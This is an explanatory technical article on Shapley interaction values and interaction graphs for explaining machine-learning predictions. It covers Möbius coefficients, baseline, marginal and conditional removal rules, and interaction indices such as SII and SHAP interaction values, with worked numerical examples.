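# Shapley interaction values and graphs of feature dependence in machine-learning explanations

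## From feature scores to interactions: the basic quantities

A Shapley interaction value measures how far the joint effect of two or more features on a single prediction of a machine-learning model differs from the sum of their separate effects. In tabular data, features are inputs such as a loan applicant's income or a house's latitude. An interaction graph shows the features as nodes and their interactions as edges. Interaction values extend the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, the study of how players might divide what they earn together. In machine learning, the Shapley value is best known through SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

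A SHAP explanation gives every feature one score, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, usually its average prediction. One score per feature is enough if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, but many models are not. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for computing interactions, gives the example of latitude and longitude, which carry separate information but fix an exact location only together. The score for latitude therefore includes a share of the location's effect, and a reader cannot tell from the score how large that share is.

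König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, found this pattern in house prices. They scored features by how much each helps to predict prices across a whole dataset. This score differs from a SHAP value but has the same problem. Longitude and latitude had limited use alone but were highly predictive in combination with the other features. Proximity to the ocean was useful alone, but the two coordinates could replace it. An ordinary importance chart for the same model has three bars, which don't show these relationships.

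Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured how often features with nearly equal SHAP values behave differently. Oh trained random forests on four datasets (insurance charges, wine quality, California house prices and bicycle rentals) and looked for pairs of SHAP values with the same sign and within 10% of each other. Oh then labeled each feature's effect by whether it stands on its own or whether the other features amplify, replace, switch off or reverse it. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of the nearly equal pairs received different labels. In one wine, alcohol had a SHAP value of 0.170, and its effect with all the other features known differed by only 0.008 from its effect with none of them known. In another wine, its SHAP value was 0.175 and the difference was 0.078. The percentages depend on Oh's labeling scheme, including a threshold for the smallest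 effect worth counting, but the contrast between the two wines does not.

### A model as a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that gives each group of players a payoff. To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as the players. A coalition is a subset of the features whose values the analyst treats as known while removing the others. The payoff rule is the value function v, which assigns a model output v(S) to each coalition S. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst needs a convention for filling the gaps, and different conventions can produce different games from the same model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice of convention as a source of controversy.

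Suppose that a lender's model scores one applicant from three features, A, B and C, and that the analyst has settled on a convention. Counting in points above the score with nothing known, the game is:

| Known features | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

A alone is worth 6 points and B alone 4, but the two together are worth 6, no more than A by itself. All three together are worth 14, more than the 12 points their solo values add up to.

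### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in v when it joins a coalition. For A this is 6 points if nothing else is known, 2 if B is known, 6 if C is known, and 8 if both are. "The contribution of A" therefore has no single answer until someone decides how to combine the four figures. Shapley's solution is to let the features arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Three features have six orders:

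| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley values are thus 6 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C. With many features it is more convenient to sum over coalitions than over orders. Writing n for the number of features and |S| for the size of S, the Shapley value of feature i is

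φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! ways, the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders in all. For three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For A this gives 6/3 + 2/6 + 6/6 + 8/3 = 6, as before.

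Other averages are possible, and the usual argument for this one is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one way of assigning values to players satisfies a short list of axioms, which Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, restate for machine learning:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is 14 in the loan example.
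- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs. The explanation of an average of several models is then the average of their explanations.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, which follows Shapley's original paper, uses only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing. The axiom requires the members of any group T to share exactly v(T) if players outside T never affect the payoff. This is ordinary efficiency when T contains everyone. If T leaves out only one player, who never affects the payoff, that player gets zero because the others already share the whole total.

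Critics single out the axiom of linearity, or its simpler form, additivity (the values of a sum of two games are the sums of their values). Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy. They also show that without it, a rule could give zero to dummy features and split the total equally among the rest. In the loan example, A, B and C would then each receive 14/3 points, regardless of what each contributes alone. Kumar and colleagues doubt that adding two games together means much in general. But the sum has a fairly natural meaning for a model that averages many smaller models, such as a random forest, so the objection seems weaker there.

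### Second-order differences

The order table contains a clue that the averages lose. B adds 4 points when it arrives first and nothing when A alone has arrived before it. The second-order difference measures such changes directly. For two features i and j and a context T, meaning a coalition that contains neither of them, it is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This is the marginal contribution of i when j is present, minus its marginal contribution when j is absent. Swapping i and j leaves the expression unchanged, so it describes the pair and has no direction.

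With C unknown, the difference for A and B is 6 − 6 − 4 + 0 = −4, because learning B cuts A's contribution from 6 points to 2. With C known, the difference is 14 − 8 − 6 + 2 = +2, because learning B raises A's contribution from 6 points to 8. A positive difference is called synergy, and a negative one is called redundancy. A difference of zero means only that the two effects add up in that context. For example, A and C have a difference of 0 without B and 6 with B, so an analyst who checked the pair only with no other features known would wrongly conclude that the two do not interact.

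Sign changes of this kind also occur in models of real data. In Oh's random forest for insurance charges, the other features added an average of 7,198 dollars to the effect of smoking for the seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted 8,804 dollars for smokers below 30. These figures are second-order differences between smoking and all the other features taken as one group. Any single number for a pair such as A and B has to combine the pair's values across contexts, and the interaction indices differ in how they combine them.

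A negative second-order difference does not always mean that two features are redundant. The sign depends partly on which way the features push the output. If two features each lower a score by 4 points and together lower it by 12, the difference is −4, although they reinforce each other. Oh gives a subtler example with two independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule that returns 1 if at least one of them exceeds 0.5. When both do, either would have been enough, and the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If the rule instead returns 1 only when both exceed 0.5, and the first feature is high and the second low, the difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, which is also −0.25. But here the low feature cancels the effect of the high one, and neither can substitute for the other.

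In tests on fitted models, Oh could never distinguish these two situations using only a feature's own score and its interaction value. After adding the summed scores of all the other features, Oh classified most cases correctly. A negative interaction value shows that the joint effect is below the sum of the separate effects, but explaining why requires the individual effects.

### Möbius coefficients

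Second-order differences depend on the context because larger groups contribute to them. The +2 for A and B with C present mixes something that A and B do as a pair with something that needs all three features. Möbius coefficients separate the two. The coefficient m(S) is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in S is present and that belongs to no smaller group. To compute it, take v(S) and subtract the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside S, including that of the empty group, which is v(no features). Written out in terms of v, the result is

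m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

with the sum running over every subset T of S, from the empty set to S itself. Game theorists also call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, point out that these are the only numbers from which one can rebuild every v(T) by adding up the coefficients of all the groups inside T.

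In the loan example, each single feature keeps its solo value because v(no features) is 0. The pair A and B gets 6 − 6 − 4 = −4. The pair A and C gets 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, and the pair B and C gets 6 − 4 − 2 = 0. The single features and pairs together account for 6 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 8 of the 14 points, which leaves 6 for the triple.

| Group | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
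| m | 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The sign changes because only the pair coefficient of −4 is active without C, while adding C also activates the triple coefficient of 6, giving −4 + 6 = +2.

Möbius coefficients give a second way to compute the Shapley value. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes it, the Shapley value takes what each group alone creates and divides it equally among the group's members. A receives its own 6 points, half of −4 and a third of 6, or 6 − 2 + 2 = 6. B receives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, and C receives 2 + 2 = 4. These values match the order table.

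B and C both receive 4 points, but this is a coincidence of how the Shapley value divides shared effects. B has a larger effect of its own, part of which overlaps with A. C has a small effect of its own, and the other half of its 4 points comes from a combination of all three features. Removing B from the full set lowers the score by 6 points, while removing C lowers it by 8. The Shapley values alone give no reason to expect this difference.

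Dividing joint effects equally can hide more than this. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. Every coalition smaller than the full set then has a value of zero, so each feature receives an equal share of the prediction whatever its own value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the model X1 + 2·X2·X3, again with independent, zero-mean features. When all three features equal 1, each receives a Shapley value of 1, even though resetting X1 to zero lowers the output by 1 and resetting either X2 or X3 lowers it by 2.

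Sivill and Flach respond by giving X2 and X3 one score as a block. This keeps the explanation short but doesn't show what happens inside the block. In the loan example, A, B and C all interact, so the block would contain every feature in the model. Reporting interactions separately keeps that detail but makes the explanation longer. Three features form seven nonempty groups, and twenty form more than a million, far too many to read or draw. Interaction indices condense the full list into values for small groups.

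### Three meanings of dependence

People who see a line between two features in a graph tend to say that one "depends on" the other. They could mean that the features interact in the model, that they are correlated in the data, or that one causes the other.

Second-order differences measure interaction in the model, that is, whether knowing one feature changes the effect of another on the output. A fitted model may contain interactions that the process behind the data lacks. When Oh fitted random forests to data from a purely additive formula, a standard Shapley interaction index still assigned some pairs values of up to about 4% of the output's standard deviation. The same index gave zero when applied to the formula itself.

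Correlation, used here to mean any statistical association, is a property of the population from which the data come, so two features can be correlated before anyone has trained a model. The correlation coefficient can be near zero for features that are strongly dependent in a nonlinear way, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns. Causation concerns what would happen to one feature if someone changed the other in the world.

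Features can interact in a model without being dependent in the data, and vice versa. In Sivill and Flach's model X1 + 2·X2·X3, the features X2 and X3 interact although they are independent in the data. In their other example, the model is X1 + X3, and in the data X2 causes X3 and X3 always equals X2. The two features are perfectly correlated and causally linked, but they do not interact in the model because its formula does not contain X2. Sivill and Flach use "interaction" for both the relationship in the first model and the one in the second example's data. This usage is common and often causes confusion.

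Some measures combine the effects of feature dependence and interaction. König and colleagues construct two processes with two features each. In the first, the features are independent and their effects add up. In the second, the features are correlated and also interact, and the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the overlap from the correlation. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variation in the outcome and the pair explains all of it, so these figures cannot distinguish the two processes.

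A model can rely on a feature that has no influence on the outcome it predicts. *General Pitfalls* reports a linear model, fitted to simulated data, that used five features and explained 94% of the variation. The five coefficients were almost the same size, but three of the features did not cause the outcome.

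## Deciding what it means to remove a feature

The loan example started from a finished table of scores. To fill in such a table for a real model, an analyst must first choose a rule for replacing the missing features. Under some rules, two features can share an edge in the graph only if they interact in the model, while under others a correlation between them in the data is enough to create an edge.

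### Baseline, marginal and conditional removal

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring features, sets out three common rules. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the input being explained, S is the coalition and R is the set of all other features. Lower-case letters stand for fixed values, capital letters for random draws from the data, and E for an average over those draws.

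Baseline removal gives each missing feature a fixed reference value b, such as zero or the feature's average:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R).

This takes only one run of the model per coalition, but the edges depend on b. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature adds anything alone and the two together add 1, so the second-order difference is 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), the model and prediction are the same, but x1 already has its reference value, so x2 gets all the credit and the difference is 0. A reference value can also have a meaning the analyst did not intend, since an income of zero is different from an unknown income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) favors the other two rules partly because they avoid a fixed baseline.

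Marginal removal fills the gaps with values from other people's records, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ].

The analyst takes a row from a background dataset, overwrites the features in S with the applicant's values and runs the model. The average output over many such rows is v(S). "Marginal" here refers to the marginal distribution of the missing features, not to marginal contributions. Many authors call the rule "interventional" because the analyst sets the model's inputs by hand, though this changes nothing in the world. The missing features normally come from one row together, so they keep their correlations with each other and lose only those with the known features. A simpler variant draws each missing feature separately. It produces even more combinations that are impossible, but the analysts in the study behind *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated it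 the clearest.

Conditional removal draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

If the known feature is a high income, the missing values come from people with high incomes. Few rows of a dataset match an applicant exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the distribution of missing values separately for each coalition. Chen and colleagues list several approaches, including fitting a multivariate normal distribution, weighting rows by their similarity to the applicant, and training a neural network to fill in the gaps. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks that other researchers have already trained to make predictions from tables. Errors in these estimates carry over into the graph's edges and are hard to quantify. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*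 (2026) reports finding no earlier method that combined conditional removal with valid large-sample confidence intervals.

Researchers disagree about which removal rule is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes marginal removal as dominant and as the rule in the most common SHAP packages. The paper on tabular foundation models, from the same year, calls conditional removal standard. The name of the software doesn't identify the rule either, because some software supports more than one. TreeSHAP, the usual algorithm for tree models, has a marginal version and one that approximates the conditional distribution from the splits in the trees. The shapiq package of Muschalik and colleagues offers both rules for tabular models.

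### The link to functional ANOVA

Fumagalli and colleagues connect the three rules to functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a statistical technique that writes a model as a sum of simpler functions:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …,

with one function for each feature, one for each pair, and so on up to the full set. The constant f_0 is the model's average output. The function f_i is the average output with x_i held fixed, minus the constant. The function f_ij is the average output with both x_i and x_j held fixed, minus f_i, f_j and the constant. Larger groups follow the same pattern of averaging and then subtracting everything that belongs to smaller groups.

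"Average" can mean any of the three removal rules, so the same model has a baseline, a marginal and a conditional decomposition. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the Möbius coefficient m(S) of a single prediction's game equals the function f_S at the explained point, because both come from the same sequence of subtractions. The coefficient of −4 for A and B in the loan example is therefore the value of a function of A and B at that applicant's values. Other applicants' coefficients are values of the same function, but switching to a different removal rule may change the function.

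Fumagalli and colleagues also show when the rules give the same game. Marginal and conditional removal do so if the features are independent, because the known features then carry no information about the missing ones. If the model is linear, marginal removal gives the same game as baseline removal with the feature averages as the baseline, even when the features are correlated. All three coincide if the features are independent and the model is linear in each feature separately, which allows products such as x1·x2. The choice between marginal and conditional removal therefore matters only when features are dependent, which is common in tabular data.

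### An additive model with correlated features

The effect of correlation is easiest to see in a model without interactions. Let f = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8. With only two features, the pair has a single context, so its second-order difference is also its Möbius coefficient.

Suppose both features are one unit above their means. Under marginal removal, knowing x1 alone gives 1 + 0 = 1, because the average of x2 is still 0. Knowing x2 alone also gives 1, and knowing both gives 2. The interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as one would expect from the formula.

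Under conditional removal, knowing that x1 is 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.8, so x1 alone gives 1.8. Likewise, x2 alone gives 1.8. The two together still give 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6.

| Point (x1, x2) | Removal | x1 alone | x2 alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | marginal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | conditional | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 1 and 1 |
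| (1, −1) | marginal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| (1, −1) | conditional | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 and −1.8 |
| (−1, −1) | marginal | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 and −1 |
| (−1, −1) | conditional | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2 | 1.6 | −1 and −1 |

At (1, 1) the two rules give identical Shapley values, so a SHAP bar chart would look the same under both. The interaction graph, however, would have a strong edge under one rule and none under the other. At (1, −1) neither graph has an edge, but the Shapley values differ by a factor of 1.8.

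The conditional interaction in this model is −0.8 × (x1 + x2). It varies from one prediction to the next although the correlation is always 0.8, so an analyst cannot infer the strength of the correlation from the edge's value. The sign is also unreliable. At (−1, −1) the edge is +1.6, which analysts would usually read as synergy, but the two features overlap there just as much as they do at (1, 1).

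*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each conditional Shapley value into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes through dependent features. At (1, 1), each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 1, and the paper's formula assigns 0.4 of it to dependence.

König and colleagues do something similar for predictive power across a whole dataset. They measure how much interactions contribute by fitting the best additive model and calculating the variance it leaves unexplained. If the outcome is x1 + x2, each feature alone explains 3.24 units of its variance and the two together explain 3.6, which is 2.88 less than the sum of the separate amounts. The additive model fits this outcome exactly, so the whole shortfall comes from dependence. In the previous section's example, where an interaction and a correlation canceled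 out, this method would show both.

### When the model does contain an interaction

Correlation can also reverse the sign of a real interaction. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) gives the example of f = x1·x2, where the two features are always equal and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Knowing either feature is enough to compute the product, so each feature's individual effect already includes the full product. Subtracting both effects leaves a conditional pair function that looks like −x1·x2.

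At the point (1, 1), the output is 1 with both features present and averages 1/3 with both removed. Under conditional removal, each feature alone also gives 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/3 = −2/3. Under marginal removal, each feature alone gives 0 because the other averages zero, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1/3 = 4/3.

The 1/3 in the marginal result also comes from the data. With no features known, marginal removal averages over real rows, where the product of the two features averages 1/3. Fumagalli and colleagues derive that, in a two-feature model with a product term, correlation shifts the marginal interaction by the covariance times the coefficient of that term. Correlation can change the size of a marginal edge, but it cannot create one in the graph of a single prediction. If no term in the model combines two features, their marginal second-order difference is zero in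 every context.

This guarantee doesn't hold for graphs of a whole dataset that use the variance of the model's output as the payoff. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.8, marginal removal gives each feature alone a variance of 1 and the pair a variance of 3.6. The pair would get an edge of 3.6 − 1 − 1 = 1.6, although the model is additive. Fumagalli and colleagues drew such a graph for California house prices and interpreted the negative edge between latitude and longitude as redundancy. Since the two coordinates are correlated in California, some of that edge may come from the covariance of their separate effects.

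### An edge to a feature that the model never reads

Now let the model be f = x1, which does not use x2, with the same correlation of 0.8 and the same point (1, 1). Under marginal removal, x2 alone gives 0 and has no edge to x1. Under conditional removal, knowing that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.8, so x2 alone gives 0.8. The interaction is then 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, and the Shapley values are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2.

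Chen and colleagues observed the same effect on feature scores in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body-mass index (BMI). BMI scored zero under marginal removal, but under conditional removal it received a share of the credit, and the relative importance of the other features fell. The result of conditional removal therefore depends on which columns the analyst lists as features, including columns that the model doesn't use.

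With stronger correlation, the features become hard to tell apart. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features and an outcome that depended on only three of them, then fitted a linear model with the correct terms. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, all four, including the irrelevant one, had equally large conditional effects on their own. Adding any feature last had little effect because the other three already supplied nearly all of its information.

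Critics of conditional removal regard such results as errors. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for marginal removal in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Sarpong and Commey summarize the argument as a claim that conditional removal confuses association with causation. For example, a loan applicant who is told that x2 mattered could change it and find that the score stays exactly the same.

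Supporters reply that the edge accurately describes the information in the features. A reader who knows x2 but not x1 can already predict 0.8 of the 1 point that x1 would contribute, and the edge of −0.8 measures this overlap. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) quotes an earlier statement of this view, that conditional values reflect dependence on "the information communicated by each feature" and not the algebra of the model. The supporters are right about the information, but the edge becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a description of how the model combines its inputs.

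### Unrealistic inputs

Marginal removal avoids such edges by ignoring correlations, so it feeds the model inputs that rarely or never occur. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, people whose x1 is 1 have an average x2 of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Only about 0.1% of them have an x2 of −1 or lower, but marginal removal pairs x1 = 1 with such values 16% of the time. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots this for two correlated features, and some of the evaluation points lie well outside the training data.

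Unrealistic inputs made by mixing feature values from different people do little harm in a linear model, since the formula is the same everywhere. A random forest or neural network has had little or no similar data to learn from, so its output for these inputs may be arbitrary. In a two-feature model, the marginal second-order difference has four terms, and the two with a single known feature are computed from such mixed inputs. An edge in the graph could then reflect the model's behavior on combinations of feature values that no real person has.

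A developer can exploit this to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP-style methods generate, so the explanations look harmless. Marginal removal is faithful to the model as a mathematical function, but an auditor usually wants to know how the model treats real people.

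Some methods take a middle course. When one column of a table determines another, *RelShap* (2026) fills in the second column whenever the first is known. In its example, the model is αx1 + βx2, and x1 determines x2. Compared with marginal removal, half of the credit for x2 moves to x1. The rule avoids contradictory rows when x1 is known, but it brings back an edge between x1 and x2 even though their effects in the model are additive. If x2 has value b and mean 2.5, the interaction is −β(b − 2.5).

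### Choosing a rule and stating it

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on whether an explanation is meant to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they tested one application of each kind. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform and ranked each applicant's features twice, by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set the features to their average values one by one, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

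This result was almost inevitable, because a linear model's marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when that feature moves to its average. The test does confirm that marginal values give a rejected applicant the information they would want about this particular model, if they can change one feature without changing the others.

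The second test used gene activity in patients with leukemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it also gave credit to genes the lasso dropped. However, they found that an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, reduces the need for conditional removal. Both tests scored single features, so they support the choice of an edge only indirectly.

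The purpose of the graph can guide the choice of removal method. For auditing or debugging a model, marginal removal is the better default, because an edge in the graph of a prediction then requires an interaction in the model. For example, it can show whether a model uses BMI or weight, a distinction that conditional removal tends to blur. If the features are strongly correlated, the analyst should also check how many of the artificial inputs are plausible. For describing what we can learn from the features about a prediction or an outcome, conditional removal is more suitable if the analyst can estimate the distributions well. It can also reveal that a model has indirect access to a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues point out that a plain correlation analysis can find features that stand in for it too. Baseline removal makes sense when there is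 a natural reference case, such as a particular accepted applicant with whom to compare a rejected one.

When an explanation serves more than one purpose, drawing the graph under both marginal and conditional removal is more informative than choosing one. In a model known to be additive, any edge that appears only in the conditional graph of a prediction comes from dependence between the features. In other models the comparison is harder to interpret, because correlation can also weaken or reverse an edge that comes from an interaction in the model.

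The removal rule belongs in the caption because readers cannot infer it from the graph. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes the reference data, the value function and any known problems that apply. One of their examples is a credit model with 1,000 reference rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. A caption for an interaction graph of that model might read: "Interactions in one applicant's predicted probability of default. We used marginal removal with 1,000 training rows. Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so some model inputs were unrealistic."

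## Choosing an interaction index

A removal rule gives every coalition a value, and the analyst must then condense those values into a few numbers that fit on a graph. In the loan example, the second-order difference between A and B is −4 points if C is unknown and +2 if C is known, but the edge between them can show only one value. An interaction index is a formula for computing that value. Several indices are in common use, and for the same game they can give edges of different sizes or even opposite signs.

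### Why the Shapley axioms leave a choice

For single features, Shapley's axioms allow only one set of values. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) extends the axioms to groups of features. Linearity and symmetry work much as before, and a feature that never changes v must have zero interaction with every other feature. Efficiency covers all groups up to the explanation order k, the largest group size that gets its own value. For k = 2, the values of all single features and pairs must add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so the nodes and edges of a graph together account for the whole prediction.

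These requirements no longer determine the values. To see why, take a game in which the output is 1 if four particular features are all present and 0 otherwise, which a programmer would call a four-way AND. Symmetry requires the four features to have the same value, a, and the six pairs to have the same value, b. Efficiency then requires

4a + 6b = 1.

If k = 1, there are no pairs and a must be 1/4, which is the Shapley value. If k = 2, there is one equation for two unknowns. Its solutions include a = 0 and b = 1/6, a = −1/4 and b = 1/3, and a = 1/4 and b = 0. The last solution would give a graph without edges for a model that consists only of an interaction.

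Every index therefore needs another principle. Any game is a sum of AND games weighted by its Möbius coefficients, so a linear index's values on AND games determine its values on all other games. Accordingly, in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) characterize methods by how they distribute "synergies", the pure joint effects of groups. Under the main efficient indices, a group with at most k members keeps its own Möbius coefficient. The indices differ in how they divide the coefficients of larger groups, which get no value of their own. In the loan example with k = 2, only the triple's 6 points need dividing.

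### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest of these indices is the Shapley interaction index (SII). The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. For features i and j it is

SII(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ second-order difference of i and j in context T ],

where the sum runs over every possible context T. The weights come from random orders of arrival, as they do for the Shapley value, except that i and j arrive together as if they were one player. The features that arrived before them form the context. In the loan example, C arrives before the pair A and B half the time, so their SII is (−4 + 2)/2 = −1. The pair A and C has differences of 0 and 6, which average 3, and so does the pair B and C.

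For a group S of any size, the weight becomes |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!. The second bracket becomes a higher-order difference, Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T with L), summed over every subset L of S. When S is a single feature, the index equals the Shapley value.

Möbius coefficients offer a shorter route, which *SPEX* (2025), a paper on explaining language models, includes among its conversions between indices:

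SII(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1),

where T now runs over all groups that contain S, including S itself. For A and B this is −4 + 6/2 = −1, and for A and C it is 0 + 6/2 = 3. The edges from C to A and to B therefore come entirely from the three-way effect. A and B have the only pairwise effect of their own in the game, yet they get the weakest edge.

The edge of −1 also describes neither context well. It suggests a slight overlap between A and B, whereas the applicant's score shows a strong overlap without C and a moderate synergy with C. Averaging can even hide an interaction completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote, in which the output is 1 if at least half of the features are present. With three features, any two have a difference of +1 if the third is absent, because both are then necessary, and −1 if it is present, because either one is then enough. The SII of every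 pair therefore averages to 0, and the graph has no edges, just like the graph of an additive model.

The recursive axiom, instead of efficiency, singles out SII. For a pair of features i and j, it requires the interaction to equal the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus its Shapley value in a game where j is always absent. In the loan example, A has a Shapley value of 5 if B is always known and 6 if B is always removed, so the interaction is −1. This gives the edge a fairly simple meaning, the change in one feature's average contribution when the other becomes known. But in *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) consider the axiom less natural than Shapley's own, because it mainly serves to derive the values of larger groups from those of smaller ones.

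Satisfying the recursive axiom means losing efficiency. In the loan example, the Shapley values alone add up to the full 14 points. Adding the three pairs brings the total to 19, and adding the triple brings it to 25. An analyst who draws Shapley values as nodes and SII values as edges therefore counts the joint effects twice. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that as features were added to a majority vote, the sum of all SII values grew without limit in magnitude and kept changing sign, although the output being explained was always 1.

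### SHAP interaction values and n-Shapley values

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, solved the double counting for pairs. Their SHAP interaction values form a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. Half of each pair's SII goes into each of the pair's two cells. The diagonal holds the main effects, meaning what remains of a feature's Shapley value after subtracting the other cells in its row. For the loan example, the matrix is:

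| | A | B | C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | −0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

Each row adds up to a Shapley value, and the whole matrix adds up to 14. Lundberg and colleagues present this as a way to separate main effects from interactions. It is easy to overlook that the matrix splits each interaction evenly between two cells. The interaction between A and C is 3, but an analyst who copies one cell into a graph will draw an edge of 1.5. Muschalik and colleagues, in their work on graph neural networks, assign the whole value to the pair, so the same interaction can differ by a factor of two between graphs that use the same index.

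Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the idea to any explanation order. They call the result n-Shapley values, while other authors call it k-SII. Groups of the largest size receive their SII, and corrections to the smaller groups restore efficiency. Writing Φ_k(S) for the value of group S at order k, the rule is

Φ_k(S) = SII(S) if |S| = k, and

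Φ_k(S) = Φ_(k−1)(S) + B_(k−|S|) × Σ SII(U) if |S| < k,

where the sum covers every group U of size k that contains S. The B's are Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in mathematics that starts with B_1 = −1/2 and B_2 = 1/6. These coefficients are exactly the ones that keep the total equal to v(all features) − v(no features).

At order 2, the rule subtracts half of each pair's SII from the value of each feature in the pair. A's main effect is 6 − (−1 + 3)/2 = 5, and the main effects of B and C are 3 and 1, as on the diagonal of the matrix. At order 3, the rule subtracts half of the triple's SII of 6 from each pair, which gives −4, 0 and 0. It also adds one sixth of the triple's SII to each main effect, which gives 6, 4 and 2. These are the Möbius coefficients, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the sequence always ends with them.

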